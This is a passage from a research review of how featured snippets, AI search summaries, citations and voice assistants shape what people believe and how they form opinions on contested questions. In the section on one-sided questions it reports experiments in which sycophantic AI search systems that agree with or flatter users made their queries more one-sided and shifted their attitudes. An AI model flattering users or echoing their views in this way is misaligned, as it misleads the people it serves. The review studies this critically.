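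Earlier research reviewed by Bink and colleagues found featured snippets in 13% to 27% of searches. The queries that trigger them are usually shorter than ten words and are often phrased as grammatical questions. The passages tend to come from prominent sites such as Wikipedia, and they answer "where" questions better than "who", "what" or "how" questions.

Extracting a passage from a page can also change its slant. Desheng Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing the Partisanship of Google Search Snippets*, ran left-leaning and right-leaning political queries on Google and compared how partisan the wording was in each snippet and its source page. For both kinds of query, the snippets were generally worded in a more partisan way than the pages. The audit covered the short extracts under search results in general, and it measured vocabulary, which is only a rough guide to a text's position.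 Still, it shows that an extract from a balanced page may not be balanced.

### Highlighted answers and clicks

People open fewer pages when a search engine puts an answer at the top. *Addressing People's Information Needs*, an early analysis of search logs, found that answers on the results page can take clicks away from the results below. In *Providing Direct Answers in Search Results*, Wu, Sanderson and colleagues (2020) tracked the eye movements of 30 people in a laboratory as each looked for answers to 20 factual questions, such as "what can cause a rash?". Some pages had one answer above the results, and others had five answers that people could browse sideways. The researchers made some answers useless, meaning they were on the right subject but did not answer the question.

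| Above the ten results | Results opened per search | Seconds on opened pages | Searches with no click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.43 | 84.5 | 1.7% |
| One useful answer | 1.63 | 54.5 | 14.2% |
| One useless answer | 1.78 | 60.3 | 5.0% |
| Five answers, first one useful | 1.30 | 40.0 | 12.5% |
| Five answers, first one useless | 1.63 | 50.4 | 9.2% |

A useful answer saves people from opening a page, so fewer clicks can mean that people found what they needed. This explanation fits less well for the useless answers, which reduced clicks nearly as much. However, only six people saw the pages without an answer, while twelve saw each of the other two layouts, so a few unusually thorough searchers among the six could account for much of the difference in clicks.

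The table also gives some reason to doubt that more alternatives lead to more exploration, since people who could browse five answers opened the fewest pages. For a factual question this is no loss, and reading five short answers may well be a better use of a minute than reading two long pages. For a contested question, whether anything is lost would depend on whether the five answers disagreed.

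In recent studies, the answer at the top is usually an AI summary. In *An Eye Tracking Study*, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) tested 36 people in November and December 2025. They used copies of Google pages with an AI summary (which Google calls an AI Overview) above the ordinary results. Participants engaged significantly more with the summary than with the links. But they still looked at the links in much the same way as people in older studies, and the top left of the page still drew the most attention. The researchers excluded health and politics. They also removed the links inside the summaries, so the results describe attention to the list, not to citations. The participants were mostly young, and nearly three-quarters had a master's degree or a doctorate.

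### When the highlighted answer is wrong

Looking at other results doesn't necessarily protect people from a wrong answer at the top. Bink and colleagues asked 96 people in the United Kingdom four medical questions, such as whether melatonin helps with jet lag and whether traction helps with low back pain. The correct answers came from systematic reviews of the medical evidence. Participants answered each question, rated the credibility of each result on a page, then answered again. Each person saw all four kinds of page, one for each question.

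| Results page | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Ten ordinary results | 69.8% | 65.6% |
| Correct snippet and nine results | 60.4% | 75.0% |
| Wrong snippet and nine results | 62.5% | 32.3% |
| Snippet contradicting the person's first answer, and nine results | 60.4% | 54.2% |

A wrong snippet cut the share of correct answers by about half, even though the researchers had balanced correct and incorrect results on the page. Right and wrong snippets both raised participants' confidence, to an average of 4.9 out of 7 in each case. Among participants who were unsure at the start, 80.4% gave the wrong answer after seeing a wrong snippet.

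The paper's significance tests appear to count each answer ten times, once for every search result the participant rated. The test statistic for the wrong snippet is 225.7, which is too large to come from 96 answers. If each answer is counted once, the fall after a wrong snippet is still far outside the range expected by chance, and the rise after a correct one is just outside it. The small declines in the other two rows are well within that range.

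Participants gave featured snippets an average credibility score of 7.8 on an 11-point scale, compared with 6.5 for an ordinary result in the top position. The box itself may not explain the difference, since correct snippets scored only 6.8 while wrong ones scored 8.5. Each question had only one correct and one wrong snippet, so the wrong ones may have scored higher simply because they were written more confidently. The box had no clear effect on how participants rated the other results.

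Participants could not open any of the pages, so the experiment models a hurried search or a spoken answer fairly well but a careful search poorly.

A highlighted passage can also help people, as the second row of the table suggests. In the vaccination experiment mentioned earlier, Ludolph and colleagues (2016) varied the text in the information panel that Google shows with its results. An easily understood text improved people's knowledge of vaccination and their attitudes towards it, compared with a text that was hard to understand or no information. Yet people rated the panel about equally useful whichever version they saw, so their ratings did not reflect this effect, as in the conversations about feminism.

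### When there is no correct answer

Medical questions like these have a correct answer, so a reader who follows a good snippet ends up better informed. *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes* (Bink, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) looks at questions without a correct answer: whether students should have to wear school uniforms, whether intellectual property rights should exist and whether obesity is a disease. The third depends partly on how you define a disease, but people give reasons on both sides.

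The 182 participants began with a neutral or mild opinion on their topic. Each saw a results page with a featured snippet for or against the claim, followed by nine results that alternated between the two sides. The same four documents always filled the first four places for a given topic, and the researchers changed which of them appeared as the featured snippet. They measured opinions before and after on a seven-point scale.

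Opinions moved by an average of 0.55 points towards the claim when the snippet supported it, and by 0.28 points away from it when the snippet opposed it. The difference of 0.83 points is a medium-to-large effect by the usual conventions (*d* = 0.70). No group saw the results without a snippet, so the experiment shows the difference between the two slants but not how far either one moves opinions compared with a plain list of results. It also cannot separate the effect of the box from the effect of its position at the top.

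Even so, the result is more relevant to contested questions than that of the answer-box experiment on Australian politicians, because these snippets came from real web pages and the participants knew something about the subject. The list below the snippet was balanced and participants could open any page on it, but only 17.6% opened any, and just over half of all clicks went to the page the snippet came from. Spending longer on the page had no detectable effect on how far participants' opinions moved.

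The researchers also sorted arguments into seven types, such as moral, economic and functional, and checked whether participants adopted the snippet's type in their own reasons. Of the 99 people whose answers they could test, 32 did, compared with the 14 or so the researchers would expect by chance. This comparison assumes that all seven types are equally likely for any topic, which is doubtful. A moral argument about school uniforms, for example, comes to mind more easily than an ecological one.

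People's written comments suggest that many were thinking about the question. One had not considered patents on medicines before and now wanted companies to license them to other producers. Another distrusted the snippet because the source did not look reputable. But a person can change their mind for good reasons and have seen those reasons only because a search engine put them first. This influence is harder to guard against than careless reading, and a warning to think critically would probably do little to reduce it.

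### Whether the cited source supports the sentence

A featured snippet copies a passage from its source, so anyone who opens the linked page can find it there. A cited chat answer links newly written sentences to pages that may support them fully, partly or not at all.

Nelson Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people check answers from four early generative search engines, including Bing Chat. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. These figures measure different failures, so an answer with one accurate citation and nine unsupported sentences would score badly on the first measure and perfectly on the second.

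*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (BBC and European Broadcasting Union, 2025) is a larger and more recent check. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged more than 3,000 answers to news questions by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, in 31% of the answers, and major accuracy problems in 20%. The answers came from the free versions of the products in May and June 2025. Newer models are likely to do better, but the study shows how common these problems were when hundreds of millions of people already used these systems. The percentages are of whole answers, so they are not comparable with the 2023 figures for sentences and links.

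An answer with accurate citations can still be one-sided, because all the linked pages could come from the same side. A reader would have to know which pages the system left out to notice the slant.

### Whether people open the links

In everyday use, people rarely click the sources cited in an AI summary. In *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, the Pew Research Center (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a results page had an AI summary, people clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They were also more likely to stop browsing altogether (26% of visits with a summary, 16% without).

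Pew observed people's own searches, so the pages with summaries answered different questions from the pages without. That difference may explain some of the drop in clicks. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran 11,372 real queries through Google in seven countries. AI summaries appeared for 49% of queries phrased as questions, 16% of statements and 4% of searches for a particular website, which nearly always end in a click. Summaries appeared for 51% of health queries but only 1% of those that mentioned Covid, which suggests that Google held them back on at least one sensitive subject. Pew's 1% figure for links inside summaries is unaffected, because it does not depend on comparing pages with and without summaries.

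People in experiments check sources more often, though still not much. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot up to ten questions of their own. Of the 1,976 answers that came with citations, participants checked the sources of 193, or 9.8%. Checking meant moving the mouse over a citation number to see the web address, which takes much less effort than opening the page. Still, 42% of those who saw citations checked at least one.

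People who rarely open cited sources are not necessarily careless. They don't need a source to learn how to boil an egg or to confirm an answer they already know is right. But readers have to decide whether to check an answer before they know whether it needs checking. Ding and colleagues found that people checked more when they trusted an answer less. If an answer sounds right but leaves out half the argument, readers have no such distrust to prompt them to check.

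### Whether a link raises trust by itself

If few people open links, most of the effect of links on trust must come from seeing them. Li and Aral tested this with 4,927 American adults and nine questions, most of them politically contested, such as whether more gun control would lead to more or less crime. Participants read answers collected from Google's AI Overviews and rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy they were. Some participants saw links with the answers and others did not. For those who did, the researchers randomly varied whether the links were valid or invalid, for example because they were broken or invented.

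Links raised trust, and invalid links raised it as much as valid ones. Links also made people more willing to share the answer with a friend. The effect was larger among people without a college degree and among those who had never worked in technology. A short explanation of how AI search works made no difference on average. Colouring parts of the text to show the AI's level of confidence lowered trust, even when some colours signalled high confidence.

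Links significantly raised trust in answers about jobs lost to AI, civilian oversight of the police and inflation policy, but not in answers about gun control, immigration, taxes, healthcare, vaccines or climate change. Many Americans already have firm views on several of the topics in the second group, so a link may matter less when people can judge an answer by whether they agree with it. That explanation doesn't fit policing, which is also contentious, and with nine topics some differences will arise by chance.

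Ding and colleagues reached a slightly different result. They attached no citation, one citation or five citations to short answers from GPT-4. Some of the citations were web pages found by searching for the text of the answer, while others were taken at random from other people's questions. Citations raised trust, and one citation raised it as much as five. People trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. People who checked a random citation trusted the answer no more than other participants trusted answers with no citation (7.55 against 7.73 on a ten-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance).

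The results probably differ because the bad links in this experiment were easy to spot. A random link could point to a page about the Moon beneath an answer about taxes, and readers could see the mismatch from the address alone, whereas an invented reference can look exactly like a real one. Both studies found that links build trust before anyone has verified them. In the smaller study, people who looked at the links could correct for this, at least when the mismatch was obvious.

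The look of a chatbot or an encyclopedia seems to matter less than the links. Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023), in *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, showed 606 people short texts on subjects such as Canada and the US Senate, with all references removed, in the layout of ChatGPT, in the layout of Wikipedia or as plain text. Readers found the texts about equally credible in all three layouts, and ChatGPT's texts as credible as Wikipedia's. They also found ChatGPT's texts clearer and more engaging. The subjects were uncontroversial and the AI texts contained no major errors, so the readers were not wrong to believe them.

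### Asking one-sided questions

A chat system can also change what people ask. People tend to prefer information that agrees with what they already think, which psychologists call selective exposure. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, tested whether AI search makes this tendency worse. In their first experiment, 115 Americans researched universal health care, federal funding for sanctuary cities (which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement) or the cancellation of student debt, and then wrote a short essay. One group used a list of search results, another used a chat system built on GPT-4, and a third used the same chat system with references. All three systems drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents per topic.

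For each person, the researchers took the share of queries that leaned towards their existing view and subtracted the share that leaned away from it. The gap was 1.5% with the list, 15.0% with the chat system and 16.2% with the chat system and references, so adding references made little difference. People made about three and a half queries each, so a 15% gap is roughly half a query per person.

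The most likely cause is that people type keywords into a search box and sentences into a chat. Keywords such as "student loan forgiveness" have no slant, whereas one participant called American colleges "greedy" before asking the chat system a question. The same probably applies to spoken questions, but participants in this experiment only typed.

The effects on opinion were mixed. People's stated views and the balance of their essays did not differ between the three groups. But when everyone then read two new articles, one on each side, people who had used either chat system favoured the article that matched their views more strongly than people who had used the list. On a five-point scale, the gap in agreement between the two articles was about 1.8 points for the chat groups and 0.8 for the list group. People did not rate the articles before the search, so some of this gap may already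 have existed.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave the chat system an opinion, which either matched the user's or opposed it.

| Chat system | People | Excess of queries favouring own view | Excess of essay sentences favouring own view | Opinion change towards own side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user | 73 | 42.9% | 51.7% | 0.27 |
| Neutral | 75 | 15.6% | 34.8% | 0.00 |
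| Disagrees with the user | 75 | 12.3% | 15.6% | 0.08 |

The last column uses a six-point scale. People whose system agreed with them asked far more one-sided questions, and their views hardened slightly. A system that disagreed with them made their essays more balanced but did not change their views. People noticed when a system opposed them, but they did not rate the agreeable system as significantly more biased in their favour than the neutral one. The neutral group came from the first experiment, so assignment to the groups was not fully random. This weakens comparisons with the middle row but not those between the other two rows.

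The model behind these experiments is now old, and the work is most useful as a record of how people behave when a system agrees with them. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), a preregistered experiment published in August, separates what an agreeable system tells people from how much it flatters them. Participants got AI search results that either favoured or opposed ranked-choice voting, in which voters put the candidates in order instead of picking one. The tone of the results was either neutral or highly sycophantic.

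Biased information had a strong effect on attitudes to ranked-choice voting, and flattery had a smaller, separate effect. In the spoken conversations about feminism, flattery was not linked to how far opinions moved, but the AI flattered almost everyone, so there was little to compare. The new experiment is better evidence of flattery's effect because it assigned the tone at random.

People who already knew something about ranked-choice voting were less affected by both the bias and the flattery. This fits the earlier experiments, where strangers' names on a ballot swayed people more than familiar ones did. It may also explain why a contrary chat system changed few minds about health care, while biased results on a little-known voting method had a strong effect. People who believed that machines are generally objective and accurate were easier to sway, but those who reported more trust in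 AI beforehand were harder to sway. One possible explanation is that regular users trust a system for what it does well and still read its answers critically. Like the experiment on school uniforms, this one compared two opposite slants and gave no group balanced results.

### What the list and the links each contribute

The first experiment by Sharma and colleagues comes closest to separating the value of seeing alternatives from the value of citations, because one chat system had links but no list of documents. Adding links to the chat had no measurable effect on how balanced people's questions were or how they reacted to the other side. The group with the list did better on both. Part of that difference comes from typing keywords, but people with the list also saw separate documents, each with its own title, and on average opened more than three that disagreed with them.

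A list of search results helps even people who open none of them, because the titles show that there is a dispute. This is the advantage most people use, and a voice assistant can provide it by saying in a few words that the question is disputed. But the effect is limited, since a snippet about school uniforms still shifted opinion toward its position when nine balanced results appeared below it.

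Citations help fewer people directly. They let doubtful readers discover that a source is irrelevant, and let journalists and researchers check thousands of answers, as the European broadcasters did. If those checks lead companies to fix their products, even people who never follow a link benefit. Such outside checking is much harder when a spoken answer has no recorded source. For ordinary users, though, a link mainly increases trust, whether or not the source deserves it.

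The strongest protection a screen offers is the chance to compare several full pages, but it is also the one people use least. In the school uniforms experiment, more than four in five participants opened no pages, and Pew found even lower rates of opening pages in everyday searches. A voice assistant that gives one answer therefore takes away less careful comparison than the layout of a results page suggests. For most people, the larger loss is that they no longer glimpse other positions without trying.

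## Testing whether people believe speech more than text

Besides removing the list and the links, a voice assistant may make whatever it reads out more believable than the same words in text. Researchers have tested this by giving people identical answers as speech and as text. People found the spoken answers slightly more believable, mostly when the answers contained mistakes. Studies of whether people are more likely to follow advice when it is spoken have found effects in both directions.

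### Why speech might be more believable

Much of this research starts from the MAIN model, which the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar proposed in 2008 to explain how people judge information from digital media. The letters stand for modality (text, sound or pictures), agency (who or what seems to be the source), interactivity (whether the medium responds to the user) and navigability (how the user moves around in it). Each feature can trigger heuristics, rules of thumb that people apply quickly and often without noticing. A smart speaker differs from a page of search results in all four respects. It talks, users tend to treat it as the author of the answer, it takes turns with them, and it gives them nothing to browse.

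*Is Hearing Really Believing?* (Gaiser and Utz, 2024) discusses two heuristics that sound could trigger. Under the realism heuristic, people trust content more when it resembles the real world, and a voice resembles a person talking. Under the distraction heuristic, a new or demanding experience leaves people with less attention for judging the content.

Utz offers a simpler explanation in *Hearing or Reading*, a short piece for the University of Tübingen. A human-like voice and a dialogue make people feel they are dealing with an intelligent being, so they assume that what they hear is true. Speech is also harder to check because listeners cannot go back over a sentence. Her example is an answer that lists the most common symptoms of appendicitis, then states that about 80% of patients do not have the typical symptoms. A reader who senses that something is wrong can look back at the previous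 line.

A voice and a conversation usually come together, but they are separable. Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, point to a rule of conversation described by the philosopher Paul Grice, that speakers try to be truthful. If people expect this of anything that converses with them, a chatbot that types its replies should benefit as much as one that speaks. The three explanations therefore predict different results:

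| Explanation | Which answers should seem more credible | Should a typed chatbot benefit? |
|---|---|---|
| A voice suggests a human speaker | All spoken answers, accurate or not | No |
| Listeners cannot reread | Mainly spoken answers with errors or contradictions | No |
| People expect the truth in conversation | All answers given as replies, spoken or typed | Yes |

Ease of processing alone, however, should make a spoken answer seem less credible than a written one. People tend to believe what they can process easily, and text is usually easier to process than speech because readers can set their own pace. The MAIN model lists rules that people may apply when judging credibility, but it does not specify which rule will prevail when they conflict.

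Some of the earlier studies that Gaiser and Utz review found that people believe sound or video more than text, and others found the opposite. In one of them, Sundar and colleagues found that people using messaging apps believed video more than text or audio, but audio no more than text. Because the results were mixed, Gaiser and Utz began with an open question instead of a prediction.

### The same answers heard and read

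Gaiser and Utz, of the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM) in Tübingen, ran two preregistered experiments with people living in Germany, 399 in the first and 398 in the second. Participants' average age was about 30. The researchers told participants they would see or hear results from a new search engine or smart speaker called Yoursearch. Half read six short answers laid out like search snippets, and the other half heard recordings of the same words in Alexa's voice.

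Two of the questions were about health, such as the dangers of e-cigarettes. Two asked for plain facts, such as the number of bones in the human body, and two asked what to do in a specific situation. In each pair, one answer was accurate and the other contained false information. For example, the answer on how to stop a nosebleed was correct, while the one on meeting a wolf included bad advice, such as feeding the wolf.

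The researchers also varied the source at random. Each answer named a reputable source (an official authority or a public broadcaster), a less credible one (such as a lifestyle magazine or a question-and-answer site) or no source. After each answer, participants rated on a seven-point scale how well the words "authentic", "believable" and "accurate" described it. The researchers averaged the three ratings to measure message credibility.

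| Answers | Experiment 1, read | Experiment 1, heard | Experiment 2, read | Experiment 2, heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.44 | 5.66 | 5.54 | 5.75 |
| Accurate | 5.79 | 5.79 | 5.84 | 5.94 |
| With false information | 5.16 | 5.48 | 5.24 | 5.56 |
| Reputable source | 5.65 | 5.80 | 5.60 | 5.81 |
| Less credible source | 5.30 | 5.40 | not given | not given |
| No source | 5.37 | 5.79 | 5.58 | 5.91 |

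Overall, listeners rated the answers about 0.2 points higher than readers did. The effect size was 0.26 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second, both small by convention. With an effect this size, a randomly chosen listener would give a higher average rating than a randomly chosen reader about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

Nearly all of the advantage came from answers with false information, which listeners rated about 0.3 points higher than readers did. For accurate answers, the gap was 0.1 points or less. (The first experiment's two figures for accurate answers are identical, which may be an error in the paper, since its statistical model puts the gap at 0.12 points, still within the range of chance.) This pattern fits better with listeners missing errors than with a voice making everything more convincing. Utz's short piece describes inaccurate information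 as "far more credible" when an assistant reads it out, which is strong wording for a difference of 0.3 points on a seven-point scale.

The average reader also found the bad advice fairly believable, rating the false answers above 5 out of 7.

The results on sources are less consistent. In the first experiment, readers marked an answer down almost as much for having no source as for having a poor one, while listeners rated answers without a source as highly as those from reputable sources. The difference in how sources affected readers and listeners was statistically significant. In the second experiment it was not, according to the main test (p = 0.17). Listeners behaved as before, but readers did not mind a missing source either. The paper is not entirely clear on this point, because its table of estimates for the second experiment still shows a significant difference for answers without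 a source.

In both experiments, listeners were no less confident in an answer when its source was missing, although they did pay attention to a source when they heard one. It remains uncertain whether readers are more alert to a missing source than listeners are. In the first experiment, listeners and readers differed most among people who cared little about the topic, but this finding did not replicate.

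The design isolates the effect of the voice well, because both groups got the same words and only one result per question. It therefore does not compare a smart speaker with an ordinary results page, where readers would have seen other answers around a false one. Participants also listened to recordings without asking anything themselves, and had nothing else to do. Gaiser and Utz suggest that people who ask a question while doing something else may be even less critical. A reference book could settle every question in the study, and none was contested.

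Gaiser developed this work in a doctoral thesis she defended in March 2026. According to IWM's *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), she found that users value the convenience of smart speakers and rarely question the answers they get. She suggests interactive functions for checking answers, but notes that these work only if people use them instead of accepting the first reply.

### An encyclopedia, a chatbot and a voice assistant

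Anderl and colleagues, from the same institute, added a typed conversation to the comparison. They showed people the same information as a Wikipedia page, a video of ChatGPT typing a reply or a video of Alexa speaking one. Half of the answers were accurate. The rest contained factual errors and contradictions, so people could catch some of them without knowing the subject. For example, one answer advised people who meet a wolf to make loud noises to avoid being noticed.

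The first experiment had 556 participants in the United Kingdom, after the researchers excluded 44 for looking up the facts online. The second had 666 participants, some of whom saw versions without brand names, but the brands made no difference.

In both experiments, people found the voice assistant's answers more credible than the encyclopedia's and were worse at telling accurate answers from flawed ones. In the first experiment, people rated the typed chatbot's answers as less credible than the voice assistant's, and they told accurate answers from flawed ones about as well as encyclopedia readers did. In the second, the chatbot's results were close to the voice assistant's, and people spotted errors less well than with the encyclopedia. The format also mattered less in the second experiment, accounting for about 3% of the variation in ratings that other factors left unexplained, compared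 with about 11% in the first.

Anderl and colleagues conclude that listening and conversation both make people less discerning. People would then be less discerning with a typed chatbot than with an encyclopedia, but more discerning than with a voice assistant. This is plausible, but the results of the two experiments differ on how much each factor contributes. The second experiment suggests that much of the apparent effect of voice may come from the answer being a conversational reply.

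The participants' other ratings also cast doubt on the idea that a voice seems especially human. In the first experiment, people rated how much they felt they were dealing with an intelligent being. The voice assistant scored 3.4 out of 7, the typed chatbot 3.7 and the encyclopedia 2.5. The difference between the voice assistant and the chatbot could be due to chance. People found speech the hardest format to follow, and those who found the information easier to follow also rated it as more credible. Speech may therefore have gained some credibility from being conversational but lost some because it was harder to follow. The researchers stress that these links are correlations, so they cannot establish what caused the ratings.

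Another experiment tested conversation in text alone. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (2026) reports that people found false health texts more credible when presented as a conversation with a language model than as an online article. Averaged over true and false texts, they rated the two formats equally credible. They gave the highest ratings to a discussion forum, where people talk to each other. As in the experiments with speech, the conversational format mainly made false answers more credible, even though these participants could reread every word.

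In *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* (2024), participants judged how likely they were to eat at a restaurant whose inspection grade was sometimes missing. People who heard about the restaurant in a conversation reacted more negatively to the missing grade than people who saw a listing like those on Yelp, and they were more likely to mention it afterwards. This appears to conflict with listeners' indifference to missing sources. One possible reason for the difference is that diners know they want the grade, while few people expect an assistant to tell them where its answer came from.

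### Whether people follow spoken advice

Believing an answer is different from acting on it. Most experiments on whether people act on an answer come from marketing, where researchers ask whether people would buy what an assistant recommends. Several of them contradict the idea that speech is more persuasive than text.

In *How social cues in virtual assistants influence concerns and persuasion*, Voorveld and Araujo (2020) expected people to follow spoken advice more readily than written advice. They asked 180 people to imagine cooking for friends and consulting an assistant about chocolate for the dessert. The assistant recommended an invented brand, either aloud through a smart speaker, aloud on a phone, or in text on a phone. People were most willing to follow the written advice (4.63 out of 7) and least willing to follow the smart speaker (3.97). Spoken advice on a phone scored 4.47,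 which was not significantly different from either. The smart speaker also caused the most worry about security, so the device may have put people off more than the voice did. People's opinion of the brand did not depend on the format.

*Is voice really persuasive?* (Ischen et al., 2022) compared a text assistant with two voice assistants, one of which also displayed the conversation in writing. The 450 participants found the text assistant more human-like than either voice assistant, and this was associated with a better opinion of the brand and a stronger intention to buy. Speech took more mental effort, which could make people more aware that the assistant was trying to persuade them, the opposite of what the distraction heuristic predicts.

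Voice quality may explain some of the disagreement. In Voorveld, Panteli and colleagues (2024), *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents*, an assistant recommended a camera to 212 people. The researchers adjusted one voice's prosody (pitch, rhythm and emphasis) to suit what the listener already knew. This voice gave people a better opinion of the brand than text did, apparently because it seemed more human and personal. The researchers suggest that synthetic speech has to reach a certain quality to have this effect. Today's assistants sound more natural than most of the voices in these experiments, so the older results may understate how persuasive speech is now.

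*Effects of voice assistant recommendations on consumer behavior* (Flavián, Akdim and Casaló, 2023) reports a clearer advantage for speech. Recommendations from a voice assistant changed people's choices more than written customer reviews did. But this comparison changed the source as well as the format, and shoppers may prefer an assistant's advice to a stranger's review for reasons unrelated to sound.

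Shopping is also a poor model for contested questions. A person choosing chocolate has little at stake, probably has no settled opinion, and knows that a recommendation may be an advertisement. Someone who asks whether basic income is good for society may have strong views but no reason to suspect a sales pitch. Even so, the marketing studies show that the small credibility advantage for speech does not necessarily make it more persuasive.

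### Whose voice, and how many

Even if speech as such adds little, the choice of voice may matter. In an experiment described in *The Sound of Persuasion*, researchers at Brigham Young University had AI agents talk to 4,300 people by phone and try to change their views on an assigned political topic. The researchers gave every agent the same instructions but randomly assigned it a male-sounding or female-sounding voice. This separates the sound of a voice from the arguments, which is hard to do with human speakers because men and women may also argue differently.

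Overall, the two kinds of voice were equally persuasive. But female-sounding voices were less persuasive when they took positions that conflict with stereotypes about women, and male-sounding voices had no similar disadvantage. The experiment had no text version, so it cannot show whether a phone call persuades more than a written chat. But it suggests that an assistant that presents both sides of a debate in the same female-sounding voice, with equally good arguments, might still make one side less convincing. Flavián and colleagues found a different pattern in shopping, where recommendations in a masculine voice were more effective in general.

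Several voices can be more persuasive than one. Lee and Nass (2004), in *The Multiple Source Effect and Synthesized Speech*, played five positive reviews of a book to 40 people. Those who heard the reviews in five different synthetic voices liked the book better, and expected the public to like it more, than those who heard one voice read all five. The listeners seem to have treated each voice as a separate person with a separate opinion. The experiment was small and used the synthetic speech of its time, but it is still a reason for caution with AI-generated podcasts with two hosts, because listeners may hear two people agreeing when one system wrote both parts.

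### What people do when a screen is available

The experiments above gave people no choice of format. In *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews*, Wardle, Urbani and Wang (2025) watched 27 Americans aged 19 to 80 use Google, ChatGPT and Alexa in 2024, and asked them to think aloud. Participants researched a question of their own and one set by the researchers, whether the herb St John's wort helps with depression. The researchers chose that question because different systems might give contradictory evidence.

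Seventeen of the 27 participants said they would not normally ask Alexa questions like these. Eight found short spoken answers convenient for simple or low-stakes matters. Most of the native English speakers ignored Alexa's voice and read the answer on the screen. Alexa usually named its sources, but eleven people thought the sources were poor. Eleven also complained that answers from Alexa and from Google's AI summaries were too brief or too confident, with no caveats or opposing views. Four suspected that Amazon's interests might influence what Alexa told them.

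These people seem far more critical than the listeners in Gaiser's research. This is probably partly because an interviewer who keeps asking whether you trust an answer encourages you to find fault with it. The participants were also better educated than average and had a screen to turn to. Alexa has changed a lot since then, so complaints about broken links and misunderstood questions may no longer apply.

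People who sincerely tell an interviewer that they don't trust Alexa may still believe its answer to a particular question, such as one about appendicitis. In experiments by Anderl and colleagues, participants rated online encyclopedias as the most trustworthy source in general, yet found individual answers more credible when they came from a voice assistant.

### Podcasts and search pages on controversial topics

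A recent experiment comes closer to contested questions, although it used podcasts instead of short answers. In *From SERPs to Sound*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) recruited 483 Americans and used six topics, including abortion, gun control, immigration and whether obesity is a disease. Each participant used a search engine results page (SERP) with an AI summary at the top and listened to an AI-generated podcast with two hosts. The page and the podcast either supported the same side or were both neutral. The researchers varied which came first and measured attitudes on a seven-point scale before, between and after the two.

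They report that people who heard the podcast first changed their attitudes more. The effect is very small (*d* = 0.10, about 0.3% of the variation), and the final outcomes were almost the same in the two groups:

| Attitude at the end compared with the start | Podcast first (243 people) | Results page first (240 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Moved to the other side | 17.7% | 15.4% |
| Became stronger | 24.3% | 25.8% |
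| Became weaker | 16.5% | 17.5% |
| Did not change | 41.6% | 41.2% |

The statistical model is another reason to treat the headline result as weak evidence that podcasts change minds more than results pages do. The significant estimate describes a difference between the groups' attitudes before anyone had heard or read anything, so the order of the media cannot have caused it. The estimates for how much attitudes changed after each medium did not differ significantly between the groups, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

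The results from the first stage alone are more suggestive. People who began with a podcast supporting the claim moved about 0.64 points further towards it than people who began with a neutral podcast. A results page slanted the same way had no detectable effect. But only two of the researchers' eight comparisons of this kind were statistically significant, and both only narrowly.

The two media also differed in content. Every results page contained five results on each side, and only their order changed, whereas a slanted podcast concentrated on sources from one side. The same problem complicates the ranking experiments described earlier.

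In an earlier study, a 2025 master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, the same lead author found that results pages and AI-generated podcasts did not differ significantly in how much they changed attitudes. The two studies provide little evidence that listening by itself changes opinions on controversial topics. They do not rule out a small effect, and listening to a podcast is different from hearing a reply of two or three sentences.

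When Wang and colleagues asked participants how they would rather learn about a topic, 58% chose podcasts and results pages together, 24% podcasts alone and 19% results pages alone. Participants found podcasts engaging and easy to fit around other activities, but said they could not verify the sources.

### How much carries over to contested questions

For short factual answers, the best estimate of the voice effect on credibility is about a quarter of a standard deviation, or 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. Two experiments with nearly 800 people produced almost the same figure, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance. But the strongest evidence comes from one institute and from recordings that people did not ask for. What an answer includes appears to matter more than whether it is read aloud. One biased spoken answer shifted preferences between unfamiliar politicians by 0.42 standard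 deviations, and opposing featured snippets produced attitudes 0.70 standard deviations apart. The comparison is rough because these figures measure opinions rather than credibility.

The voice effect is probably smaller for one-sided answers than for false ones. Listeners were too generous mainly towards answers with errors, and a reader could catch some of those errors by looking back. A one-sided answer made up of true statements has no errors to catch, so people who get only that answer are in much the same position whether they hear it or read it.

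Speech could do more harm than text when a contested answer rests on a factual claim. Suppose an assistant says that a basic income trial made people work much less, then two sentences later gives a figure showing hardly any change. A reader is more likely than a listener to notice the contradiction. Firm opinions could help people reject a false claim or lead them to accept one that suits them.

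The finding about missing sources probably carries over better to contested questions, where it matters a great deal whether a claim comes from a campaign group or a statistics office. If listeners treat an unsourced answer like one from a public authority, leaving out the campaign group's name gives its claim credibility it has not earned. However, none of these studies tested this with contested questions, and Gaiser and Utz's second experiment suggests that readers may make the same mistake.

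No experiment here compared people's opinions after they heard or read the same short answer to a contested question. Until one does, it is safest to assume that a one-sided answer shown alone on a screen misleads people about as much as a spoken one. Adding a transcript would help people catch contradictions but would not supply the missing side.

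## Deciding which questions need more than one answer

A voice assistant that always gave two sides, to avoid leaving one out, would mislead listeners about settled questions. If it answered "Do vaccines cause autism?" with one argument for and one against, listeners would think that scientists are split. Designers therefore need a way to tell contested questions from settled ones. Teachers have the same problem in the classroom, and philosophers of education have argued about it for more than forty years.

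### Three tests for a contested question

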